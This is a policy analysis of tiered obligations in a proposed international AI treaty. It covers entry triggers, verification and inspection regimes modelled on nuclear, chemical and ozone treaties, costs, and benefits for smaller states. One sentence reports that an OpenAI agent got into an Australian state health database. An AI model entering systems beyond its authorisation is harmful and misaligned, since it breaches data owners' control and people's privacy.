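How long all this takes matters more in AI than in trade or development. Take state F from the earlier example, with 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and suppose its share grows by 40 per cent a year:

share after t years = 3 × 1.4ᵗ per cent

The treaty has a 5 per cent trigger, requires two successive annual counts above it and gives a year's notice.

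| Year | F's share (%) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | Nothing |
| 1 | 4.2 | Nothing |
| 2 | 5.9 | First count above the trigger |
| 3 | 8.2 | Second count, and notice begins |
| 4 | 11.5 | Duties bind |

By the time F has any upper-tier duties, its share is more than twice the trigger. In general, if a state's share grows at a rate g, and the rule requires k annual counts and n years of notice, then between the first count above the trigger and the day the duties bind the share grows by a factor of:

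(1 + g)^(k − 1 + n)

For F this is 1.4², or almost 2. F's chip stock grows by more than that, because the world total is growing too. If that total rises 2.5-fold a year, F's stock rises 3.5-fold a year (1.4 × 2.5). F would then have about 12 times as many H100-equivalents when its duties begin as at the first count above the line.

The UN's timetable for least developed countries would be far too slow here. F would be reviewed in years 0, 3 and 6 and then given three years' notice, so its duties would not bind until year 9. If its growth continued until then, which is unlikely, it would have 62 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

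There are several ways to shorten the delay.

| Rule | Duties bind | F's share then (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two counts, a year's notice | Year 4 | 11.5 |
| Two counts, three months' notice | Year 3¼ | 9.0 |
| One count, a year's notice | Year 3 | 8.2 |
| Forecast in year 1, confirmed by the count in year 2 | Year 2 | 5.9 |
| Two counts that include licensed sites due within two years, a year's notice | Year 2 | 5.9 |

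Three months' notice is realistic only if the state has done the legal work in advance. Every party could pass the laws required for the upper tier when it joins the treaty, with a clause that brings them into force when it moves up.

A forecast lets the notice period run before the state reaches the threshold. In year 1 the technical body sees that F has risen from 3 to 4.2 per cent, projects 5.9 for the next year and issues a provisional notice. If the next count confirms the projection, the duties bind at once. If F's growth stalls at 4.5 per cent, the notice lapses and F has spent some money preparing for duties that don't yet apply. Governments will argue about the forecasting method, but a wrong forecast does little harm because the duties don't bind until an actual count confirms it.

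Building plans are better evidence of future capacity than a trend line, because a large data centre needs a site, permits and a grid connection long before the chips arrive. If the treaty counts licensed capacity due within two years, F's count is already 5.9 per cent in year 0 and 8.2 per cent in year 1, so F gets both counts and a full year's notice and is still bound by year 2. Companies announce many data centres that they never build, so the count should include only sites with permits, a grid connection and construction under way. It also has to cover every state's plans, because a state's share of future capacity can't be calculated without the future world total.

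Combining licensed plans with upper-tier laws passed in advance looks like the best option. It still uses two counts, so one inaccurate figure cannot move a state to another tier, and a government does not have to do a year's work in three months.

The exit line for the upper tier should be lower than the entry line. Suppose a state's annual counts are 5.2, 5.3, 4.8, 4.7, 5.1 and 5.4 per cent. With a single line at 5 per cent and two counts needed to move in either direction, the state would qualify for the upper tier after the second count, for release after the fourth and for the upper tier again after the sixth. With an exit line at 3 per cent, it would enter after the second count and stay. The UN leaves a similar gap, since a country's income must be at or below $1,088 to join the list of least developed countries but reach $1,306 to pass the income test for leaving it.

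The lower exit line also reduces a problem with using shares. When state A doubled its computing power in the earlier example, D's share fell to 3.9 per cent and E's to 3.2, though neither had switched off any chips. Both would now stay in the upper tier. But if A doubled its computing power again, D's share would fall to 2.3 per cent and E's to 1.9, and both would drop out with all their data centres still running. To leave the upper tier, a state should therefore have to show that its own stock of chips has shrunk, as well as its share. If its developers still hold the weights of a dangerous model, the duty to guard those weights should last as long as the developers hold them, however few chips the state has left.

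### Incentives around the line

Bangladesh and Nepal openly asked for more time, without disputing their figures, and got it. A government that has more to lose and whose figures are harder to check may prefer to stay below the threshold, or to appear to be below it.

A state's stock of chips can grow quickly without crossing a share-based threshold. A state with 4.9 per cent of the world's stock can expand it 2.5-fold a year and never enter the upper tier, provided the rest of the world expands at the same rate. The simplest remedy is to add an absolute threshold, so that a state enters the upper tier at 5 per cent or at a fixed number of H100-equivalents, whichever comes first. The parties would have to revise the fixed number as chips improve.

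A state just above a threshold can get back under it by hiding relatively few chips. If the world total is 30 million H100-equivalents, a state with 5.1 per cent needs to conceal only a little over 30,000 of them to fall below 5 per cent. That is about a tenth of the lowest estimate of what smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. A state can also keep a lighter status after outgrowing it, without hiding anything, as Saudi Arabia long did with a nuclear reporting exemption meant for states with very little nuclear material. The treaty could remove part of the reward for concealment by requiring a state found with undeclared chips to make its contributions from the year it actually crossed the threshold, with no notice period.

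Much of the temptation to stay below a threshold comes from how sharply obligations increase there. Suppose the upper tier starts at 5 per cent and costs $200 million a year, while the lower tier costs nothing. A state at 5 per cent then saves $200 million a year by getting its figure down to 4.9. If the charge is instead $40 million for each percentage point, the state pays $200 million at 5 per cent and $196 million at 4.9, so the same reduction saves only $4 million. A sliding scale suits payments better than inspections, because a state either admits inspectors to a site or does not, but the number of visits could still rise gradually.

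Some governments may want to be in the upper tier. Belarus and Kazakhstan sought heavier climate duties partly because the duties came with allowances they could sell. In an AI treaty, the attraction would be a council seat or the prestige of being counted among the AI powers. If votes depend on chips, a state at 4 per cent has a reason to buy more, so the treaty would encourage the build-up it was meant to control.

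Drafters can avoid that by tying eligibility for a council seat to the upper-tier duties. If any party that opts into all of those duties can stand for the council, even with 1 per cent of the world's computing power, extra chips bring no extra votes. A few states might join for the status alone and perform the duties badly, so the treaty should let the council suspend the vote of a member that falls behind, while keeping that member bound by its duties.

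## Setting inspection and reporting duties for each tier

A treaty that imposes the same prohibitions on every state may still need tiers for verification, because some states need much more evidence than others to show that they are complying. If a treaty bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a state whose only AI chips are 64 H100s in a university can let inspectors in and show them the usage records. A state with 3 million chips has to account for hundreds of sites, and other parties may still suspect that it has left some out.

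Drafters can place the heaviest burden of proof on the states with the most capacity and inspect them most, because a state with many chips could break the ban quickly. Alternatively, they can focus inspections on the states most likely to have a hidden programme, which may be states that have declared very little.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is closer to the second rule. It requires inspections only in states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, since only they could break that promise in secret. If an AI treaty's ban covered every party, that reasoning would not exempt the most capable states from inspection, because they would have made the same promise.

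### Nuclear safeguards

States without nuclear weapons must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the model text, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), the state keeps accounts of all nuclear material in its peaceful activities and reports them to the agency. Inspectors take their own measurements and compare them with the state's accounts. They concentrate on the stages of production and use that involve material that could readily be made into a weapon.

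An older set of IAEA rules expresses this principle as a number. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more:

effective kilograms = weight in kilograms × enrichment²

Under nuclear safeguards rules, a hundred kilograms of reactor fuel enriched to 5 per cent counts as 100 × 0.05² = 0.25 effective kilograms, while the same weight enriched to 90 per cent counts as 81. A plant that reprocesses no more than five effective kilograms a year gets at most two routine inspections, but inspectors may visit a larger one at any time. An AI treaty could weight chips similarly, so that a thousand chips joined by fast cables counted for more than a thousand scattered across a hundred offices.

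Checking a state's accounts reveals little about material it never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme despite its comprehensive agreement. The IAEA's board responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional further agreement that requires states to report more and gives inspectors access to places that hold no declared material. The agency normally gives 24 hours' notice, or two hours for another building on a site it is already inspecting. A state can ask for managed access, for example to protect commercial secrets, but this must not stop inspectors from answering the question that brought them there.

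The IAEA also adjusts its effort to each state's abilities. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), staff estimate how long a state would need to obtain weapons material by each technically possible route. They class routes of two years or less as near-term and those of five years or more as long-term, and they check the shorter routes more intensively. Among states without weapons, greater capacity therefore brings more inspection.

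The five recognised nuclear-weapon states have voluntary offer agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA chooses which of the offered civilian facilities to inspect, and the state can withdraw material later. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, the IAEA's findings on these states cover only the selected facilities.

| Agreement | States | What the IAEA can conclude |
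|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive safeguards | States without nuclear weapons | Declared material remains in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive safeguards plus Additional Protocol | 138 of those states in June 2025 | After a full evaluation, all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use |
| Voluntary offer | The five nuclear-weapon states | Material in selected facilities remains in peaceful use, or the state withdrew it as the agreement allows |
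| Comprehensive safeguards with the original Small Quantities Protocol | 13 states in June 2025 | No conclusion |

In June, the EU (2026) told the IAEA's board that the agency had reached the wider conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63. But a right to inspect does not guarantee access. In 2025 the agency could not verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium because Iran did not cooperate, even though its comprehensive agreement remained in force.

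### Saudi Arabia's exemption

The Small Quantities Protocol is the nuclear system's light tier. A state qualifies if its nuclear material stays within limits set by the model agreement, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2024). The limits include one kilogram of plutonium and ten tonnes of natural uranium. The original 1974 text suspended most reports and all inspections. Because it suspended even the initial inventory, the IAEA could not verify that a state qualified, as Mayhew and Pirnavskaia (2022) point out in *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols*.

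The IAEA's board revised the standard text of the small quantities protocol in September 2005. The new version restored the requirement to report an inventory of nuclear material and the agency's right to inspect, and it excluded any state that had decided to build a nuclear facility. But the board could not impose the new version on states that already had the old one. Twenty years later, 13 states still had the old version, and the agency has stopped drawing any safeguards conclusion about them.

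Saudi Arabia got the original protocol approved in June 2005, three months before the revision. In 2018 it began building a small research reactor in Riyadh. Under the original protocol, its exemption would end only when nuclear material entered the reactor, so it could finish nearly all the construction without ordinary inspections. During those years, according to VOA, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said repeatedly that the kingdom would develop nuclear weapons if Iran did.

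In 2023 the Saudi energy minister announced that the kingdom would give up its exemption under the small quantities protocol, according to The Algemeiner's *Saudi Arabia Says It Plans Tougher IAEA Checks on Its Nuclear Activities*. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, had been calling these protocols a "weakness" in the non-proliferation system. Saudi Arabia formally requested the change in July 2024 and aimed to complete it by the end of December, according to Nuclear Engineering International (2024). UNIDIR's *Harmonizing the minimum nuclear non-proliferation commitments of States in the Middle East* (2025) dates the withdrawal to November and links it to the kingdom's plans for nuclear power. Saudi Arabia had still not signed the Additional Protocol at the end of 2025, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' list.

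Saudi Arabia followed the rules in keeping the exemption, and an unfuelled research reactor is weak evidence of a weapons programme. The problem was the protocol, under which the exemption ended only when fuel arrived, even though the permit and the construction site had been visible for years. An AI treaty would have the same flaw if it gave a state light duties until the chips in its new data centre were switched on.

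### Chemical plants and climate reports

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bases most of its industrial reporting duties on the chemical and its quantity. The same thresholds apply to plants in every member state.

| Chemical | Plant must declare above | Routine inspections possible above |
|---|---|---|
| BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kilogram a year | 10 kilograms a year |
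| Thiodiglycol, used in making mustard gas and ink | 1 tonne a year | 10 tonnes a year |
| Phosgene, a poison gas used in making plastics | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |

For the less dangerous plants, such as those making phosgene, the convention also limits routine inspections in each state. If a state has declared n such sites, the yearly maximum is:

3 + 0.05n, or 20, whichever is lower

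A state with 100 sites can receive up to eight of these inspections a year, and a state with 340 or more can receive up to 20. Under the formula, the limit rises with the size of the industry, but more slowly.

States that declared chemical weapons have much heavier duties. They must pay to destroy the weapons and, unless the convention's council decides otherwise, for the inspectors who monitor the destruction. This puts the cost on the states whose weapons made inspection necessary, but it can fail when a state has no money or is at war. When Syria joined in 2013 and said it could not pay, other governments covered much of the cost through trust funds.

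The rules for challenge inspections are the same for every party. Any party can request one at any place in another party's territory. Inspectors have to give only 12 hours' notice before they arrive in the country, but the state can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site, so five days can pass between the notice and their entry. No party is known to have used this right, perhaps because governments fear the embarrassment of finding nothing or a request against themselves in return.

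Article 13 of the Paris Agreement differentiates in another way. It replaced separate reporting systems for developed and developing countries with a single system that gives flexibility to developing countries that need it "in the light of their capacities". Parties report their emissions every two years, except that the least developed countries and small island states may choose when to report. A developing country that lacks the necessary staff or data can, for instance, report on three greenhouse gases instead of seven. It has to identify the problem and estimate when it will fix it, but reviewers cannot question whether it needs the flexibility.

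Letting each state judge its own capacity to report would suit yearly statistics on minor AI incidents, but it would be a bad way to register chips. A state that wanted to hide a cluster could say it lacked the staff to count its chips, and nobody would be allowed to dispute that.

### The reporting load under MIRI's draft

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require every party to register each cluster above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days. The register lists the location, type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Each party must update it at least every 90 days, and must give 14 days' notice and wait for approval before moving AI chips, even within the country. A broken chip counts as a working one until the treaty's technical body has certified its destruction.

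Suppose one state has a single university cluster of 64 H100s, and another has 300 data centres with 3 million H100s in total. Suppose chips last five years and each site has one monitoring post staffed around the clock, which takes about five people.

| Yearly load | One university cluster | 300 data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Site updates | 4 | 1,200 |
| Chip entries to check | 256 | 12 million |
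| Chips whose destruction needs certifying | 13 | 600,000 |
| Monitoring staff | 5 | 1,500 |
| Chips per member of monitoring staff | 13 | 2,000 |
| Maximum challenge inspections | 20 | 20 |

The second state has far more to do, but the first has about 150 times as many monitoring staff per chip. The technical body might narrow this gap by using cameras at the university. Scher and colleagues also suggest moving small clusters into larger data centres, where their owners could use them remotely, but a state with only one cluster has no larger site at home to move it to.

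The limit of 20 challenge inspections has the opposite effect. In the first state, 20 inspections could cover the university and 19 other suspicious buildings. In the second, using all 20 on declared sites would cover only 7 per cent of them and leave none for undeclared sites. The limit would suit states of such different sizes better if it rose with the number of sites, as in the chemical weapons formula but without that formula's ceiling of 20.

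### A lighter regime that keeps challenge inspections

How often inspectors need to visit depends on how fast a state could break the ban. At 40 per cent of peak speed, n H100s would complete a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP in:

10²⁴ ÷ (n × 4 × 10¹⁴) seconds ≈ 29,000 ÷ n days

The next table compares this time with Scher and colleagues' estimates of how easily others could find an undeclared site of the same size.

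| H100s | Time for a forbidden run | How easily others could find the site |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | About 450 days | Probably with difficulty |
| 1,000 | 29 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 3 days | Probably easily |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Easily |

Undeclared clusters of around a thousand chips are the most difficult to deal with, because they may be small enough to escape notice but could complete a forbidden training run in a month. Someone could put one in a state with almost no declared chips or in one with hundreds of data centres, so states under the lighter regime must face the same challenge inspections as other states.

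A state could qualify for lighter duties if all its registered chips, including those on order, would need at least a year to complete a forbidden run. Under the present figures, that means about 79 H100s. Using 8-bit numbers could roughly halve the time, so inspectors should visit twice a year. Defining the limit as a time usefully makes the number of chips allowed adjust automatically when the ban changes. If the parties lowered the ban's threshold to a third of 10²⁴ FLOP, a state with lighter duties could hold only a third as many chips.

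| Duty | MIRI's draft | Lighter regime |
|---|---|---|
| First register | Within 120 days | The same |
| Updates | Every 90 days | Every year |
| Notice before moving chips | 14 days | The same |
| Monitoring of registered clusters | Continuous | Two visits a year, with sealed usage records between them |
| Challenge inspections | Access within 24 hours | The same |
| End of lighter duties | Not applicable | When a permit or chip order would take the state over the limit |

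The full first register lets inspectors check from the start whether the state qualifies, which corrects the worst fault of the original Small Quantities Protocol. Ending the lighter duties at the permit stage corrects the fault that Saudi Arabia's case exposed. The treaty should also let the parties revise the regime for all states at once, so that no state can keep an outdated version for another 20 years.

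A small government may find it hard to receive inspectors within 24 hours. An easy partial solution, used in the Additional Protocol, is to give inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year. A state under the lighter regime would also need an official whom the treaty body could reach at any time. The state could fairly object to the whole arrangement if challenge inspections were automatic on its territory while the United States and China could still veto inspections on theirs, as MIRI's draft allows.

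### What verification can do in 2026

Inspectors could use the simplest method immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors visiting declared data centres to count the chips and install cameras that would show if any were removed. This would establish where the chips are, but not what they are computing.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 technical methods of monitoring, verification and enforcement, and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed.

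| Method | Readiness in April 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Usable now | Takes many people and is not continuous |
| Measuring a site's power use | Usable now for rough estimates | Cannot distinguish AI training from, say, climate modelling |
| Recognising training from power and network data | Usable now if the operator cooperates | Nobody has tested it systematically against deliberate evasion |
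| Locating a chip by the delay of its signals | Near-term | A determined state might relay signals to fake a location |
| Signed proof from the chip of what it ran | Needs research | Does not yet work across many chips |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research | No working prototype designed for the purpose |

Locating chips is one of the more practical ideas. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the response. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip whose response arrives within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

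Counting operations on the chip would be far more useful, because it would measure exactly what the treaty limits. But according to another estimate he cites, chip makers would need between 18 months and four years to develop chips that can do this, and those chips would need four more years to become common enough. If work began in January 2027, they would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

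Until then, inspectors would depend on indirect signs of training. In one study, software recognised AI training in 95 per cent of cases, but the operators were not trying to fool it. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow cables, since training needs much more communication between chips than running a finished model does. But this difference is shrinking. Developers have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and in one project the computers exchanged updates only every 38 minutes. Reinforcement learning reduces the difference further, because much of its computation consists of running the model.

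The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more hopeful. It concludes, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of its schemes would install special-purpose verification hardware in the data centres, which may be quicker than replacing the chips. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* relies more on inspectors, who would work alongside staff, question them and examine the equipment. It argues that this would make an unapproved run extremely hard to conceal, which is convincing for declared sites, but the inspectors would not be present at undeclared ones.

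Ansari recommends verification hardware that leaves traces of tampering for inspectors to find. The hardware does not have to withstand every attack by a government, because although a state laboratory could probably open and alter a few chips, he doubts that it could do this to thousands. The IAEA already uses this approach at nuclear sites, where it has more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 surveillance cameras, according to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues. Governments have yet to prepare an equivalent for AI. In August 2026 the think tank IFP was still urging the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

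### Who pays, and whose secrets are at risk

A flat charge for each monitored site would burden the smallest owners most. If a monitoring post has five staff who each cost $150,000 a year, it would cost $750,000 a year. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, 64 H100s cost about $2 million, so the university would pay more than a third of its chips' value each year. A data centre with 10,000 H100s, worth about $310 million, would pay about a quarter of 1 per cent.

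A fairer rule would follow the chemical weapons model and charge the upper tier for continuous monitoring in proportion to its computing power. The common budget would pay for visits under the lighter regime and for challenge inspections, so that no state had to pay because it was under suspicion. To discourage malicious requests, the treaty could copy another chemical weapons rule, under which the council considers charging a requesting state that has abused the procedure.

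States in the upper tier would risk exposing more secrets, since their data centres hold model weights, training methods and military work. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that talks on a complete nuclear test ban stalled in 1963 partly because the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests. Daley argues that better analysis would not end this conflict between detecting cheating and protecting secrets in AI, because tools that extract more evidence of cheating from a record can also extract more secrets.

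For sensitive sites, Scher and colleagues propose more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. That would protect military secrets. But upper-tier states probably have most of the sensitive sites, so they could end up admitting inspectors to a smaller share of their data centres than a state with one university cluster. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that using different methods could weaken the agreement if parties thought it unfair. A drafter could reduce this problem by requiring the same level of certainty at every site, even where the methods differ, and by requiring states to shut down chips whose use inspectors could not verify. MIRI's draft already contains the shutdown requirement.

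States outside the upper tier have a different reason to worry about secrecy. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body passes everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Both would get the location of every registered cluster in Brazil or Kenya, but Brazil and Kenya would have no similar right to American or Chinese data. The IAEA, by contrast, may not share safeguards information with other states, except for what its board needs and summaries that the states concerned have agreed to publish.

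The United States and China would probably insist on raw data about each other, because neither would trust a summary. They have a weaker claim to other parties' data. The technical body could let the two exchange their own records in full and keep other parties' registers confidential, releasing details to the council only when a question about a particular site remained unresolved.

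## What states with less capacity receive in return

Suppose a state owns 64 H100s and has never trained a large model. A ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would have almost no effect on it this year, since its chips would need about 450 days to finish such a run. But the state would give up the chance to build more later. If its government sees a 5 per cent chance of having a frontier AI industry worth $20 billion within ten years, that chance is worth about $1 billion (0.05 × $20 billion), before any discount for the wait. A government with India's prospects would put the figure much higher.

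The ban also protects the state from other countries' models. For instance, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that Australia's prime minister revealed in September 2026 that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a state database of health statistics. But a state would get much of this protection without joining, as long as the states with the most chips complied, so the treaty has to offer members something extra. It can offer money, technology, security and a vote.

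### Money from the ozone fund and the climate treaties

The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence that financial help persuades states to join a treaty. China and India held out for such help, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10*, developed countries pay into the fund according to the UN's scale of assessments, on top of their other aid. The fund must meet "all agreed incremental costs", the extra amount a developing country spends because of the treaty.

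Donors pledged $5.14 billion to the Multilateral Fund between 1991 and 2025, of which the fund paid out $3.90 billion, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. By June 2026 the fund had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries. Its budget grew from $160 million for 1991 to 1993 to $965 million for 2024 to 2026, the fund reports.

Because the fund covers compliance costs, most of its money goes to countries with a lot to phase out. It has approved $350 million for countries that consume low volumes of the chemicals and $3.71 billion for the others. An AI fund on this model would favour middle-sized AI powers over the poorest states. It could be fairly cheap, at $108 million a year if each of 144 countries needed one monitoring post costing $750,000 a year. But that money would pay for inspections, while most governments want help to develop AI. Drafters would have to add that purpose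 explicitly, because developing AI is not a compliance cost.

The Montreal Protocol also acknowledges, in Article 5, that developing countries' compliance will depend on the money and technology they receive. A developing country that has done what it can but lacks support may notify the secretariat, and the other parties cannot start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to consider the case. An AI treaty could use the same rule for reporting or testing duties. Applying it to a ban on catastrophic training runs would be dangerous, because late payment would then excuse a run that could harm everybody. For the ban, a better remedy is to suspend the vote of a state that has not paid, as the UN Charter does for members two years behind on their contributions.

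Neither remedy helps if the parties agree on too little money. An expert panel estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.692 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 the parties settled on $695 million, of which only $360 million was new contributions, the Ozone Secretariat reports. The $695 million total is 41 to 57 per cent of the estimate. The secretariat calls the package adequate, but many delegates said it did not reflect real needs, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

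Climate treaties promise far larger sums in looser terms. The UN climate convention requires the states in its Annex II to provide "new and additional" money to developing countries, but does not set each state's share. In Baku in November 2024, governments adopted a goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries taking the lead. They also called on all actors to work towards $1.3 trillion a year from public and private sources. If the total falls short, no particular state will have broken a commitment. India objected immediately after the adoption, calling the sum far too small. By the OECD's count, donors reached an earlier goal of $100 billion a year in 2022, two years late.

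Badanova points to a narrower, more enforceable duty in Article 9(5) of the Paris Agreement, which requires developed countries to report every two years how much public finance they expect to provide. It is much easier to prove that a country failed to report than that it gave too little. An AI treaty could go further by listing each upper-tier state's contribution in an annex, so that everyone could see which states were behind.

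### Nuclear technology and the dispute over Article IV

Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states that can help others with peaceful nuclear energy to cooperate in doing so. Much of this help goes through the IAEA, which supports projects such as cancer treatment and crop breeding. In the early 2020s the agency asked members for roughly €90 million a year in voluntary contributions for this work. The regular budget, which members must pay, covered most of the roughly €150 million a year spent on safeguards, so funding for inspections was more secure than funding for assistance.

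Developing countries have complained about this for decades. They also object to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting states agree among themselves what to withhold. In 2008 the group exempted India, which has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, from its main restriction. India could then buy reactors and fuel without the limits that other buyers had accepted, which made accepting them look like a bad deal.

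The suppliers can also defend their record. Article IV protects only peaceful uses, and technology sold for peaceful use can help to make a bomb. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s, and India used plutonium from it in its 1974 nuclear test. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that the IAEA has been remarkably successful by most assessments, including at promoting nuclear energy. But Article IV doesn't specify how much technology suppliers must share, which kinds, or by when, so neither side can prove whether the suppliers have kept their promise.

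The ozone treaty's technology clause is only slightly firmer. A draft in UNEP's *Some Language for Consideration by the Parties Regarding Transfer of Technology* (1990) asked each party to take "every practicable step" to transfer substitutes on "fair and most favourable conditions", and both phrases ended up in the treaty. They leave much room for argument over patents and prices, but the fund could at least pay for a licence.

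### Security

A security guarantee could be worth more to a small state than money, but it is hard to make credible. In 1994 Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory. Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom promised in return to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. The 1994 promise did not oblige the United States or the United Kingdom to defend Ukraine.

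An AI treaty could include smaller promises that recipients can check. Upper-tier states could warn all parties within hours when a model escapes, share fixes for software flaws that their models discover, and send specialists to help a government under attack. The United States and China already have a narrow deal on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Extending incident warnings to every party would require little of the two countries, although they may not want to publicise flaws before repairing their own systems.

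### What the AI proposals offer

O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), named after Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, proposes that the United States and its allies lead a group of states that regulate frontier AI, share its benefits and keep dangerous systems from outsiders. Belfield combines an International AI Agency with a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The draft by Scher and colleagues at MIRI also mentions benefits for states that join.

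UN Secretary-General António Guterres called in February 2026 for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI, according to the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries. In his 2025 report on the idea, he said the fund would help every country secure a "minimum irreducible AI capacity" in skills, computing power, data and models. The proposal concerns development and is not part of a safety treaty.

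| Proposal | Who makes the promise | What they promise | If they break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | States that gain most from frontier AI | Help that recipients choose, such as cheap access to models, computing power to run them, training or cash | Expulsion and loss of access to chips, in principle |
| Secure Chips Agreement | States that export advanced chips | Permission for compliant states to import them | No stated remedy for the importer |
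| MIRI's draft | A coalition led by the United States and China | Possibly security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses | No duty that a recipient could enforce, as worded |
| UN Global Fund for AI | Voluntary donors | Money for skills, data and computing power | Nothing, since donors owe nothing |

O'Keefe makes the most generous offer. He would oblige the main beneficiaries to contribute, and wants recipients "in the driver's seat" when negotiators decide what to share. But he names no sum. His sanction is to cut members off, which the group could do to a poor member that broke the safety rules but could hardly do to the United States, whose companies design the chips, for failing to pay. The United States also seems an unlikely leader at present. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council in September 2026 that dialogue on AI "cannot be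 allowed to drift toward global governance".

In Belfield's scheme, importers must regulate frontier AI and track their advanced chips. Exporters would have strong leverage over them because chips go out of date quickly, so a state could not stockpile enough to ignore a later export ban. However, permission to buy is worth little to a government that cannot afford the chips. Belfield also gives the scheme's agency the task of promoting access and sharing benefits, but that would need its own budget. He acknowledges that critics may find the scheme as unfair as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If the treaty gave importers a right to chips once inspectors had found them compliant, they would at least be better off than under the American AI Diffusion Rule of 2025, which Washington wrote alone and abandoned within months.

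MIRI's draft is the vaguest about what help states would receive. Scher and colleagues write that security and access to infrastructure "could" encourage states to participate, and their preamble speaks of "seeking to preserve access" to the benefits of AI. Neither phrase obliges anyone to provide help. Article I is firmer because it reserves supervised AI activities for parties, but this is more a penalty for staying out than a benefit of joining.

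The UN fund has a funding figure and a purpose, but Guterres presented it as an option for voluntary financing. Negotiators could make it part of the bargain by requiring upper-tier states to pay into it.

### Votes as part of the bargain

Giving other states a vote costs the upper tier no money, and it gives those states a way to protect the rest of what they have been promised. MIRI's draft gives them no vote. Scher and colleagues say its two-member council emulates the IAEA's board, but it resembles that board only slightly.

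| Body | Who pays | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Fund | Developed countries | Two-thirds of the parties voting, with a majority of both developed and developing countries |
| IAEA board | All members of the agency, largely by capacity to pay | 35 states, normally 13 that the outgoing board designates and 22 that the members elect |
| MIRI's council | Council members only | The United States and China, by consensus |

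The IAEA board reserves seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology, but each of them has one vote and no veto, and the elected members outnumber them. Under MIRI's draft, the council may invite parties without a seat to join its debates and see sensitive information, but they cannot vote.

A state that accepts inspectors and gives up a future industry is contributing to the treaty, as is a state that funds its budget. One can defend MIRI's arrangement on the ground that those who pay should decide, but that defense counts only financial contributions. The Multilateral Fund gives developing countries half the seats on the executive committee that approves projects, even though developed countries provide the money.

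Suppose an AI treaty has 100 parties, five of them in the upper tier, and all of them vote. Under a simple two-thirds rule, the upper tier could not block a decision by itself. If the rule also required a majority in each tier, as the ozone fund's does, neither tier could change the treaty's terms alone, because any three upper-tier states could block a decision, and so could any 34 of the others.

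The United States and China would probably reject the double-majority rule for the training ban, since the other three upper-tier states could help outvote them. A drafter could require the consent of both countries to raise the ban's threshold, and use the double majority for budgets, assistance and changes to other parties' duties. The lower tier would then have power over what it receives, while the two leading AI states would keep control over the limit they care about most.

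### Sharing access without sharing the capability

All these offers depend on whether a state can receive useful AI without receiving what the treaty restricts. It arguably can, because using a model is different from training one. A ministry could use an existing model over the internet to translate health advice or process tax forms while the weights stayed in a guarded data centre elsewhere. The provider could refuse dangerous requests and close the account. The American security think tank CNAS (2025) recommends that the US government help other countries get useful AI applications, partly to reduce their demand for their own frontier computing power.

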